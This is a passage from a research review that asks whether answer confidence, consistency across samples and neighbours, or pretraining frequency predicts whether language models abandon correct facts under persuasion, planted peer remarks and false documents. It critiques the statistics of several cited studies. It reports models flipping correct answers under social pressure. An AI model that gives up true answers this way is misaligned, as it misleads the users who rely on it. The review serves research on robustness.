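The effect of a visible first answer depended on whose answer it seemed to be. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Seeing its own earlier answer therefore makes a model less likely to change it. The initial probability cannot reflect this effect, because researchers measure that probability before the answer enters the conversation.

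Kumaran and colleagues also fitted regressions to a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The regression that used only initial confidence fitted worst. Adding the advice improved the fit, and adding whether Gemma could see its first answer improved it again. The full regression also closely matched Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems that had not been used to fit it. In that regression, initial confidence had a weight of 1.14 and a visible first answer had a weight of 1.42. If confidence was entered on a scale from 0 to 1, seeing its first answer did more to make Gemma keep it than going from no confidence to full confidence.

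The experiment provides limited evidence about misinformation, for two reasons. First, it counted changes of answer in either direction, and Gemma initially got only about three quarters of such questions right, so some changes were corrections. Second, Gemma changed about one answer in eight (calculated from the published averages) even when it saw neither advice nor its first answer, and its less confident answers changed more often in that condition too. Part of the link between confidence and change therefore comes from instability that is present without any persuasion.

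### From group averages to single facts

For Gemma 3 12B, the linear relation between initial confidence and change of mind has an R² of 0.96. Each individual answer either changes or does not, so an R² that high must describe the average rates of groups of answers. It doesn't show how well confidence predicts whether a given answer will change. Suppose the share of answers that change falls in a straight line from 60% for the least confident answers to 40% for the most confident, with answers spread evenly between. The R² for the group averages is then 1, while the AUROC for individual answers is 0.57.

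By the same arithmetic, ClashEval's slopes of −0.1 and −0.45 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.65 if probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half of all replies followed the document. Kumaran and colleagues give a correlation across individual answers for one model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek. It was −0.11, so confidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in whether the model changed its answer. That model is a poor test case, though, because it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

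*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) comes closer to a direct test over several turns. It covers nine models that reason before they answer, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 700 four-option questions, and each correct answer then faced eight challenges in random order. Some challenges only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to experts or to the majority, and two argued for a specific wrong option. The model's earlier replies stayed in the conversation, so the study tests models that have already committed to an answer.

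For one model, which they do not name, Li and colleagues split 579 correct answers into thirds by confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 193 | 9.3% |
| Middle third | 193 | 6.7% |
| Highest third | 193 | 6.2% |

The thirds fall in the expected order, but the percentages represent 18, 13 and 12 answers, and a gap of six between the top and bottom thirds could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the table implies an AUROC of about 0.55. Li and colleagues report 0.57, but for telling right answers from wrong ones. They describe their confidence scores as averages for each question. If those averages include replies from later in the conversation, the scores partly result from the persuasion, so they aren't predictions of its effect.

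The share of answers that flip also affects what such a table can show. Under the same eight challenges, GPT-OSS-120B flipped at least once on 5% of the questions it had initially answered correctly, and Claude 4.5 did so on 52%. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases after three turns of misleading argument on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The table of thirds can't show whether a weak link between probability and resistance in a model that rarely flips would become stronger under arguments that overturn half its answers.

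The link also does not always run in the expected direction. Huang and colleagues found that initial stated confidence was higher for answers the model kept than for answers it changed in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B, but lower in Qwen 2.5-7B.

### Probabilities bunched near 1

Correct answers tend to have probabilities close to 1, which leaves little variation for predicting resistance to persuasion. The scores Li and colleagues collected averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a minimum of 75%. Li and colleagues attribute this narrow spread to overconfidence, arguing that writing out a long justification raises the model's confidence in its answer.

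Their measure probably also contributed to the weak result in the table of thirds. They used the length-normalised probability of the whole phrase "The correct answer: X", which they treat as five tokens, only one of which is the answer. If the model is certain of the four fixed tokens, an answer letter with probability 0.71 scores 0.935, and one with probability 0.24 still scores 0.75. If the letter itself is nearly certain by the end of the reasoning, most of the variation in the score comes from the fixed words, which have nothing to do with the fact. The result is therefore weak evidence that answer probability in general fails to predict resistance.

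Bunching near 1 matters less if the scores are still in the right order, because under Bayes' rule even tiny differences in that range can decide whether a belief survives. The rescaling in the Gemma experiment spreads these scores apart by dividing their log odds by 3.3, which turns 0.99 into 0.80 and 0.9999 into 0.94.

Reversing that step turns Gemma's thresholds of 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96, for advisers of 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy, into raw probabilities of about 0.982, 0.9997 and 0.99997. All three would fall in the highest of ClashEval's ten equal ranges. A study that groups raw probabilities this way can miss a strong link between probability and resistance to persuasion among the model's most confident answers, which matter most for a claim about well-known facts.

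Rescaling the probabilities leaves AUROC unchanged, but noise in them can lower it. If a small change in a question's wording moves the probability of the answer from 0.9997 to 0.998, the ranking of confident facts may reflect the wording more than how firmly the model holds them. A researcher can check this by asking each question in two or three ways and comparing the rankings before trying to persuade the model.

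### Other reasons for the link

Confident answers may hold up because the false answers used to challenge them are implausible. Plausibility clearly affects whether a model changes its answer. In one ClashEval example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the source listed 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the passage it was shown listed 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the passage listed 300 mg.

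In Farm, Xu and colleagues used the Natural Questions set twice, first trying to persuade models that the right answer was false, and then trying to persuade them of a specific wrong answer that GPT-4 had chosen as the most fitting. GPT-4 changed 34.3% of its correct answers when the target was a denial and 10.8% when it was a specific wrong answer. For ChatGPT the rates were 63.3% and 47.8%, and for Llama-2-7B-chat they were almost equal. The questions and right answers were practically the same both times, so a model's initial confidence could not have predicted the difference.

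If easy questions also have less believable alternatives, the ease of the question produces both the high confidence and the resistance. This is true of the latitude task, because Kumaran and colleagues made the wrong option for Gemma by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude. The options are only 2 degrees apart for a city at 4 degrees, but 30 degrees apart for a city at 60 degrees, where the higher wrong option would be the latitude of the North Pole. Gemma's confidence may still predict resistance well on this task, because it already takes the alternative into account. It is less likely to do so in a conversation where the persuader chooses a false answer that the confidence did not account for.

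Yes/no questions raise a different problem, because a model may favour one of the two words whatever the question. Suppose a model knows two facts equally well, at odds of 9 to 1, but has a habit of saying "yes" that triples the odds of that word. If the right answer to the first question is "yes", its odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the right answer to the second is "no", its odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. A message that divides the odds of each right answer by 10 then overturns only the second. Confidence correctly predicts which answer flips, but the habit causes the difference, and rewording the questions to swap the right answers would reverse the prediction. Farm's confidence analysis used only yes/no questions, and Xu and colleagues do not report separate results for the two answers.

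Low probability may also mark lucky guesses. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 64.4% of the BoolQ questions correctly. If it never chose "don't know" and guessed at even odds whenever it did not know the answer, it would have guessed right as often as wrong, and 55% of its correct answers would have been luck. Such answers should be easy to overturn because the model has no stored fact behind them. The probabilities in Farm may then have separated facts from guesses without showing which of the model's real facts were more secure. A stricter filter would test this. *Illusions of Confidence?*, for example, required 30 correct samples out of 30, which removes guesses that vary from one run to the next.

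## Is consistency across rewordings and related questions a better predictor?

Consistency across related questions predicts flips, even among facts a model answers correctly in every sample, but the effect is modest. Consistency across rewordings might also predict them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Besides self-consistency, paraphrase consistency and neighbour consistency, researchers have measured stability by how far they can raise the temperature before the model stops answering correctly.

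### Repeated samples

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) tested self-consistency directly in April and May 2023. ChatGPT solved a problem and then debated it with a simulated user, a second copy of ChatGPT that had been given a wrong solution. They debated each problem twice, and each spoke first once. ChatGPT failed if either debate ended in agreement on a wrong answer. The paper measured ChatGPT's confidence as the share of nine samples that reached the right answer.

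Of the 14 tasks, the link was strongest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ChatGPT failed on 41.6% of these problems overall and on 35.1% of those it had solved in all nine samples. The gap between the unanimous problems and the rest is larger than this, because the overall figure includes both. If the unanimous problems made up 60% of the set, the failure rate for the rest would be 51%. But across all 14 tasks, the failure rate for unanimous problems was below the task's average on seven and above it on seven. Some of these figures probably rest on very few problems, since ChatGPT's average confidence was only about 60% on three tasks. Most of the tasks also call for reasoning rather than recall, and ChatGPT's own solution was already in the conversation.

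*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine, in a test that involved no persuasion. More consistent models reproduced more of a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur (coefficient 0.147, standard error 0.334), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect in either direction.

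Semantic entropy, which also comes from repeated samples, did no better in an earlier test with planted passages. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) replaced the correct answer in Wikipedia passages with a similar one and measured how far each passage shifted the answers of three 7-billion-parameter models. Semantic entropy did not predict which answers would shift. Answers shifted most for facts with few or no recorded edits in Wikidata, which one might expect to be the most settled. The way shifts were measured may partly explain this, because answers concentrated on one option have further to move than answers already spread over several. A large shift also does not necessarily mean that the model's answer flipped.

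Researchers sometimes treat consistency as a sign that a model holds a fact firmly. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), an early study of conflicts between documents and stored knowledge, showed each model its own earlier answer as the only evidence and dropped the question if the model then changed its answer. This filter removes some weakly held answers, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many of the remaining answers could still be easy to overturn.

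### Rewordings

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If a model answers 80% of the wordings correctly, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that gets every wording wrong scores 1, so the share of wordings answered correctly would be a more useful predictor in a persuasion test.

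A direct test would measure that share for each fact, run a persuasion test, and check whether facts with lower shares flip more often. No published study seems to have done this. If a study kept only the facts that the model answered correctly in every wording, paraphrase consistency would be the same for all of them and could not predict which ones flip. One solution is to filter on a single wording and measure consistency on the others.

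Some indirect evidence suggests that training can make a model more resistant to misinformation without making it more consistent across paraphrases. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 to keep its reasoning steady when a user suggests an answer. The researchers also tested the trained model on 600 questions with ten paraphrases each. Its answers were no more consistent across paraphrases, with an entropy of 1.10 bits, compared with 1.01 for the original model and 1.10 for a control. Consistency and resistance could still be linked across the facts that a single model knows.

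Other studies have reworded the pressure but have not used rewordings to predict its effect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process images as well as text, using four wordings of each of five pressure conditions. Differences between conditions were 2.1 times as large as differences between wordings of the same condition, measured by standard deviation in log odds. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) phrased each of 90 test cases in three ways and found only moderate agreement between phrasings on whether a model held its position or gave way.

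A single persuasion test is a noisy measure of how resistant a fact is, and this affects the evaluation of every predictor. Suppose that half of a model's facts flip under 70% of wordings and the other half under 30%. A researcher who knew which half each fact belonged to would still predict the result of a single test with an AUROC of only 0.70. Testing each fact against several wordings of the same argument would evaluate the predictor more fairly.

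### Related facts

The main evidence on neighbour consistency comes from *Illusions of Confidence?*, released in January 2026 by Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Farm). They collected 2,000 facts that do not change over time, 500 each from natural science, arts and culture, social science, and sports. DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote related questions, called neighbours, about each correct answer. Some ask about an attribute of the answer, some about a logical consequence, and some ask the model to pick the answer out from similar alternatives. After automatic checks, a web search and a vote by three human experts, each fact had an average of about eight neighbours.

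Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB) combines the model's accuracy on the target question with its accuracy on the neighbours:

NCB = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of correct answers among 30 samples for the target question, and each of p₁ to pₘ is the share among ten samples for one neighbour. If the target scores 1.0 and four neighbours score 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, NCB is 1.0 × 0.36^(1/4), or about 0.77.

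If any neighbour scores zero, the product is zero, however well the model does on the others. Xu and colleagues describe no correction for this. In the example, if the weakest neighbour scored 0.1 instead of 0.5, NCB would be 0.52, but if the model got that neighbour wrong in every sample, NCB would be 0. The rule can also rank a model that guesses above one that gets most neighbours right. Of the nine neighbours that DeepSeek initially proposed for each fact, six were yes/no questions and three had three options. On such a set, a model that guessed at random each time would score about 0.44, while one that answered eight neighbours perfectly and always got the ninth wrong would score 0.

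Xu and colleagues derive NCB from Bayes' rule to approximate the odds that a model has connected knowledge of a fact rather than an isolated memory. The derivation assumes that a model with only an isolated memory would rarely answer all the neighbours correctly, and that its answers to different neighbours are independent. NCB is best read as a ranking, since it does not give the probability that a belief will survive. The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on how the score is calculated, because high-NCB facts still held up better when Xu and colleagues used only a fifth of the neighbours or weighted the three types differently.

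Two tests placed interfering text before the target question. The peer-pressure test used invented remarks attributed to other AI systems. The source-authority test used claims attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous forum post to the journal *Nature*. Each test had one version that contradicted the correct answer and one that only stated true facts about a wrong answer. In an example of the second version, one model had correctly named Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii in 1859, but answered "no" when asked whether she was remembered as the founder of a hospital there. After a peer's remark that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the co-founder.

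Xu and colleagues tested four open models on facts they had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and compared the 35% with the highest NCB with the 35% with the lowest. The table gives the drop in accuracy after one planted item:

| Model | Facts per group | Peer pressure, high NCB | Peer pressure, low NCB | Source authority, high NCB | Source authority, low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 233 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
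| Qwen3-30B | 250 | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 161 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 215 | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The drops are percentages of the starting accuracy, which was at least 99.4% in every group, so they are almost the same as percentage points. By a rough calculation, the peer-pressure gaps of 9.6 to 11.3 points are between 2.4 and 3 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A similar gap appeared in versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

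The prediction is much less certain for a single fact. If each drop equals the share of facts that flipped, the peer-pressure results imply an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.60, even with the middle 30% of facts excluded. Most low-NCB facts did not flip, and some high-NCB facts did.

The gaps look larger for the top and bottom 5%, but these groups contain only 27 to 36 facts. Under peer pressure, Qwen3-30B lost 51.0% of its accuracy on the lowest group and 12.3% on the highest. For the Thinking version, the losses were 17.0% and 13.1%, a difference of about one fact in 27. The Thinking version also lost less accuracy on its lowest 5% than on its lowest 35%, the reverse of what a graded measure should show.

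The gap also depends on how the model answers. When OLMo2 reasoned step by step before answering the source-authority questions, its accuracy fell by 21.9% on high-NCB facts and 22.6% on low-NCB facts, so NCB barely predicted how much accuracy fell.

### Why the pilot drop was so much larger

Before the main test, Xu and colleagues ran a pilot on 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When a group of invented peers all gave the same plausible wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In the main test, the same model was still 70.8% accurate on its low-NCB facts.

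One difference from the pilot is the amount of pressure, since the main figures come from a single planted item and pool false claims with true but distracting ones. More pressure did not bring the main results down to the pilot's level. Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 62% on low-NCB facts and 81% on high-NCB facts when all the peers gave the wrong answer, and about 60% and 80% with up to ten opposing peers. If these groups are again the bottom and top 35%, overall accuracy would have been about 50% even if the model had got every fact in between wrong.

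The pilot and the main peer test must therefore have differed in some other way. At least some of the questions were different, because the pilot used 995 and only about 700 of the main facts passed the same filter for this model. The prompt may also have mattered. In the main peer test, it told the model to answer "based on your training", which may have encouraged the model to trust its own knowledge, but the account of the pilot doesn't give the exact prompt. Xu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The pilot is good evidence that perfect self-consistency does not guarantee resistance, but it provides no evidence about NCB because it did not compare high- and low-NCB groups.

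### What else could explain the NCB gap

The high-NCB facts were better known and less difficult than the low-NCB facts. DeepSeek-V3 rated each fact's popularity and difficulty from 1 to 10, and the median popularity was about 7 in the high-NCB group and 4 in the low-NCB group. Xu and colleagues report these differences but do not control for them, for example by comparing high- and low-NCB facts of equal popularity. NCB could therefore predict resistance partly because it is related to popularity, which may predict resistance on its own.

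Answer probability is another possible explanation. All the facts in the test had a self-consistency of 1, so the result shows that NCB adds information beyond self-consistency, but not that it adds any beyond answer probability, which can still vary among these facts. At the temperature of 0.7 that Xu and colleagues used, an answer with a raw probability of 0.90 and a single rival appears in about 96% of samples, so it would pass the 30-sample filter 28% of the time. If the low-NCB group contained more of these answers, they could account for some of the gap. All four models are open, so a researcher could check this from their token probabilities.

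The source-authority test is also hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues built its false claims from the same neighbour facts that they used to calculate NCB. For example, one model correctly answered that a railway line in Maine started in Belfast, but wrongly answered that Belfast was not in Waldo County. When the planted text presented "Burnham Junction is located in Waldo County, Maine" as a verified record, the model switched its answer to Burnham Junction. Its mistake about the county left no reason to prefer Belfast. NCB should predict resistance to that kind of text well, but it may do worse when the misinformation is unrelated to the neighbours, so the test in which peers only named a wrong answer is cleaner.

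The scoring, by contrast, may understate the gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Xu and colleagues calculated accuracy only over replies that gave an answer, and this model declined to answer more often on low-NCB facts. Counting its non-answers as lost answers would widen the gap.

Most importantly, the interference in the NCB study consisted of planted opinions and documents, and nobody argued with the model over several turns. Even one reasoned argument can overturn most of a model's correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models with an argument for a wrong option after they had answered an exam question correctly. The flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and one-sentence arguments worked about as well on average as ten-sentence ones. These rates can't be compared directly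 with the drops in the NCB study because the models and questions were different, but NCB has not yet been tested against this kind of argument.

Xu and colleagues also use the idea behind NCB to train models, which a later section covers.

### Higher temperature

The Factual Robustness Score measures how much sampling randomness an answer can withstand. Fastowski and colleagues tested it on five models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o-mini. From each of three datasets, they used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and asked each question ten times at every step. The breaking temperature *t* is the first temperature at which fewer than half of the replies are correct.

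The score combines *t* with *H*, the average token entropy of the original answer:

f = (1 − H)^d × (t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

The exponent *d* sets how heavily the score penalises uncertainty, and the simplest version uses *d* = 1. The Canberra answer, with an entropy of 0.10, scores 0.75 if it breaks at a temperature of 1.2 and 0.70 if it breaks at 0.6. If an answer never breaks, Fastowski and colleagues set its score to 1.

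That rule leaves many facts tied at the top. An answer that breaks can score at most 0.8, so Qwen2.5-14B's average of 0.935 means that at least two thirds of its answers never broke. The score cannot rank those answers, just as self-consistency cannot rank facts that a model gets right in all 30 samples. The score also seems to depend on the type of answer. Numbers were the most robust and people's names the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because names take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to go wrong.

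Entropy and breaking temperature were only weakly related. Their correlation averaged −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, so entropy accounted for about 23% and 6% of the variation in breaking temperature, respectively. Fastowski and colleagues conclude that the two measure different aspects of robustness and that a robustness score needs both.

They did not test whether the score predicts resistance to persuasion. They asked every question without documents or counter-arguments, which they list as a limitation. There is also reason to doubt that breaking temperature would predict resistance well. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and one wrong answer the remaining 0.1. At temperature 2, it still answers correctly 75% of the time, so the fact never breaks. If the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over 1,000 wrong answers, the fact breaks at temperature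 1.4, because the higher temperature raises the probability of all of them at once. A persuader usually argues for one false answer, so the fact with a single likely wrong answer may be easier to overturn, even though it never breaks.

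## Do facts that are common in pretraining data resist longer?

Researchers can estimate how common a fact is in pretraining data without querying the model, unlike confidence or consistency. In most tests, models follow a false text less often when it concerns a well-known subject. But nearly all of these tests use a single contradiction, so they don't show whether models also resist for longer when a fact is common.

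### Why repetition should help

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model's weights after each prediction to make the actual next word slightly more probable. A thousand sentences naming Canberra as Australia's capital push the weights in the same direction a thousand times, while a fact that appears twice may have little effect on them.

Studies of recall support this. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention both its subject and its answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model with public training data, through pretraining. The probability of recalling a fact rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going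 from 100 to 1,000.

Better recall of common facts doesn't by itself show that they resist misinformation longer. If repetition raises the probability of the right answer, a persuader should need stronger evidence to overturn it. But a model that has read a lot about a subject has also read many names associated with it, and some of those are plausible wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that correct answers rose from 5% for the least popular subjects to 52% for the most popular, while errors that draw on real associations with the subject rose from 1% to 14%.

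### How researchers estimate frequency

The most direct method is to search the training data for a name. This is possible for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents. A co-occurrence count includes only documents that mention both the subject and the answer, so it better reflects how often the fact itself appears. It still includes documents that mention Australia and Canberra without stating how they are related.

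When the training data are private, researchers usually rely on Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used page views to build PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata facts of varying popularity. Page views seem to be a reasonable substitute on average. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often names and their aliases appear in pretraining data and found that these counts correlate strongly with Wikipedia popularity across different types of subject.

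However, popularity affects recall more in some models than in others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranked subjects by popularity, measured as their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's recall (the share of reference facts it reproduced) was 0.34 for the least popular group and 0.47 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed at about 0.09 across all groups.

### Capital cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran the first direct test of whether models resist a false statement more when the true fact is common in pretraining data. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others to create 62,992 prompts. Each prompt made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about that country's capital. They tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and the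 older GPT-2 family.

The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital. The same pattern held for how often the country and its capital appeared together. Larger models gave more real capitals overall, starting with those of the countries mentioned most often.

Models were also less likely to repeat a well-known false capital, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. One possible reason is that a model that has learned that Beijing is the capital of China has a second fact that conflicts with the claim, in addition to the country's real capital. A study of frequency has to control for how common both the subject and the false answer are in pretraining data.

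*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models, using a general word-frequency list instead of counts from the Pile. In 17 of the models, the real capital won clearly more often for common country names, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 and a rate at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of names than for the least common tenth. Qwen3-14B showed no frequency effect, and neither did Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested.

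Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models trained on far more text may store even rare facts securely, or the word list may be a poor match for Qwen's training data. A simpler explanation is that the models almost never gave the real capital, so there was almost no variation to predict. In a sample of 2,000 prompts in the standard format, Qwen3-14B gave the real capital 0.0% of the time and Qwen3-32B 2.1%. When the same false sentence was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, both models gave the real capital about 95% of the time. A frequency effect could easily appear with some wording that produces rates between those extremes.

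### Before and after the model has answered

The fullest test on recent models is Jeripity Venkata's May 2026 preprint. He took 450 PopQA questions, 150 from each of three bands of monthly page views: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490. In one condition, the model read a false sentence followed by the question. In another, the model first answered the question. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the same false sentence and asked again.

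The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence, in percent:

| Model | Alone, obscure | Alone, popular | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, middle | After own answer, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
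| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

When the false sentence came alone, four of the five models almost always followed it, whether the subject was popular or obscure. When the models had first committed to an answer, all except Gemini followed the sentence 21 to 31 points less often for popular subjects than for obscure ones.

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a regression for each model, with the logarithm of page views as the predictor. The coefficients ranged from −0.38 for GPT-5.5 to −0.50 for Gemini. Gemini's coefficient is the largest but also the least certain, because it depends on the few false sentences that Gemini rejected. It is no longer statistically significant if hedged replies count as a separate outcome.

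Claude's coefficient of −0.391 corresponds to the odds factor given earlier, 0.68 (e^−0.391) per unit of log page views. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, so one unit could be a 2.7-fold increase in page views (natural log) or a tenfold increase (base 10).

The percentages in the table suggest that the regression uses the natural logarithm. Claude's odds of following the sentence were about 20 to 1 for obscure subjects and 2.5 to 1 for popular ones, an eightfold difference. With base 10, the coefficient would produce only a 5.3-fold difference, even between the least and most viewed subjects in the whole set. A second regression, which pools the models and adds the number of Wikidata edits, has a coefficient of −0.918. This is about 2.3 times the typical single-model value, which is the change that switching to base 10 would cause, so the larger coefficient probably does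 not mean a larger effect.

With natural logarithms, ten times as many page views multiply Claude's odds by 0.41. Suppose it follows 95% of false sentences about subjects with 200 views a month:

| Monthly page views | Odds of following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 7.7 to 1 | 89% |
| 20,000 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 200,000 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

Popularity clearly helps, but even a subject with a thousand times as many readers would lose more often than it won.

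When the three bands are used to predict single answers, the AUROC calculated from the table is 0.67 to 0.71 for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama, 0.59 for DeepSeek and 0.54 for Gemini. The values for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama are higher than those implied by the NCB results, but the comparison is unfair because the NCB study included only facts that the model knew.

### Known facts or firmly held facts?

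Jeripity Venkata did not limit his test to questions his models initially answered correctly. Since models are more accurate on popular subjects, popularity may have predicted which answers were initially correct rather than which correct answers would withstand misinformation. He lists this as a factor he did not control for.

One of his side analyses partly tests whether popularity does more than separate known facts from unknown ones. In a third condition, the prompt contained "You said" followed by the model's earlier answer and then the false sentence, all in one message. Llama followed the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. If popularity only separated known facts from unknown ones, Llama should have followed at least 56.6% of the false sentences about popular subjects, even if it had known every answer. It followed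 52.7%. That gap is within sampling error, but it would be wider if Llama did not know every answer, which is realistic, so popularity probably has some effect of its own in Llama.

The same check is impossible for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which followed 94% to 98% of the false sentences in that condition. Putting the model's answer in the user's message had little effect on these models. GPT-5.5 followed 98.2% of false sentences when the user's message reported its answer and 84.0% when the answer appeared in its own earlier turn. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that seeing an answer makes a model more likely to keep it only if the answer appears to be the model's own.

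### Does popularity matter only after commitment?

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the outcome depends on the quality of the document when a model sees only a document, and on the strength of the model's stored knowledge when its own answer is also in the conversation. Venkata also finds that an instruction about which source to trust can override both factors.

His percentages are compatible with popularity mattering even before the model commits to an answer. A model that follows 99% of false sentences can hardly follow more of them for obscure subjects, so an effect on the odds would barely show in percentages. DeepSeek's odds of following the false sentence were 2.3 times as high for obscure subjects as for popular ones when the sentence came alone, and 2.4 times as high when it came after the model's own answer. For Llama, the ratios were 6.9 and 4.7. Claude's odds were eight times as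 high for obscure subjects when the sentence came after its own answer. When the sentence came alone, Claude followed it for 98.7% of popular subjects. The same eightfold ratio would have meant 99.8% for obscure subjects, which can't be distinguished from the 100% it scored with only 150 questions.

DeepSeek's first ratio is based on only four obscure and nine popular questions where it did not follow the sentence, so the match may be luck. But another of his experiments gave a similar result. He told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, and did not show them any earlier answer. On 100 questions, Llama followed the false sentence for 55.9% of obscure subjects and 27.3% of popular ones. The figures were 76.5% and 39.4% for DeepSeek, and 11.8% and 0% for Claude. So popularity predicted the outcome even without a prior commitment, once the models no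 longer followed the false sentence nearly every time. The simplest reading is that both commitment and the instruction make models less likely to accept the sentence, which makes an existing popularity effect easier to see.

### False targets that are too easy to reject

Jeripity Venkata's random draws produced another absurd false target besides the Assyrian king. The false sentence named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired decades after he died.

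Random targets can create a popularity effect even if models hold all facts equally firmly. A model needs to know when *Breaking Bad* aired to see that Farrow could not have directed it. It is likely to know the date of a famous series but not of an obscure film, so it will probably notice this kind of mistake only for the famous subject. A persuader who chose a director from the right decade would remove this advantage.

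Jeripity Venkata inspected 60 false sentences that Llama had rejected without any prior commitment and found that most concerned facts Llama had learned, while a minority were implausible in this way. When he removed all 60 and repeated the analysis of Llama's answers after commitment, the association with popularity fell from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but remained statistically significant. This test is harsh because it also removes cases of real resistance, and it does not cover the other models. Nobody has repeated the experiment with false targets matched for plausibility and popularity.

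This unreviewed, single-author preprint has other weaknesses. Many of its questions concern the directors, genres and authors of creative works. Its discussion section gives GPT-5.5's rate after commitment as 94.6% for popular facts, but its results section gives 71.0% for popular facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. The results section fits the other analyses, so the error is probably in the discussion. Jeripity Venkata promises to release the raw answers on publication, and other researchers could then limit the analysis to known facts without collecting new answers.

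### Facts that never change

*DYNAMICQA*, the 2024 study in which semantic entropy did not predict shifts, appears to contradict the idea that models resist misinformation better on settled facts. Marjanović and colleagues compared 2,500 "static" facts, which had no recorded edits in Wikidata, with 2,495 that editors had changed more than once. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage and counted how often it adopted an answer from the passage that it had not given before. Llama-2 did so for 78% of static facts and 61% of edited ones, Mistral for 71% and 52%, and Qwen2 for 61% and 45%.

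These figures are weak evidence about misinformation. Each question appeared once with the original passage and once with an altered one, so half of the passages were true. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the questions correctly. The model's own answer was therefore usually wrong, and adopting the passage's answer was often an improvement.

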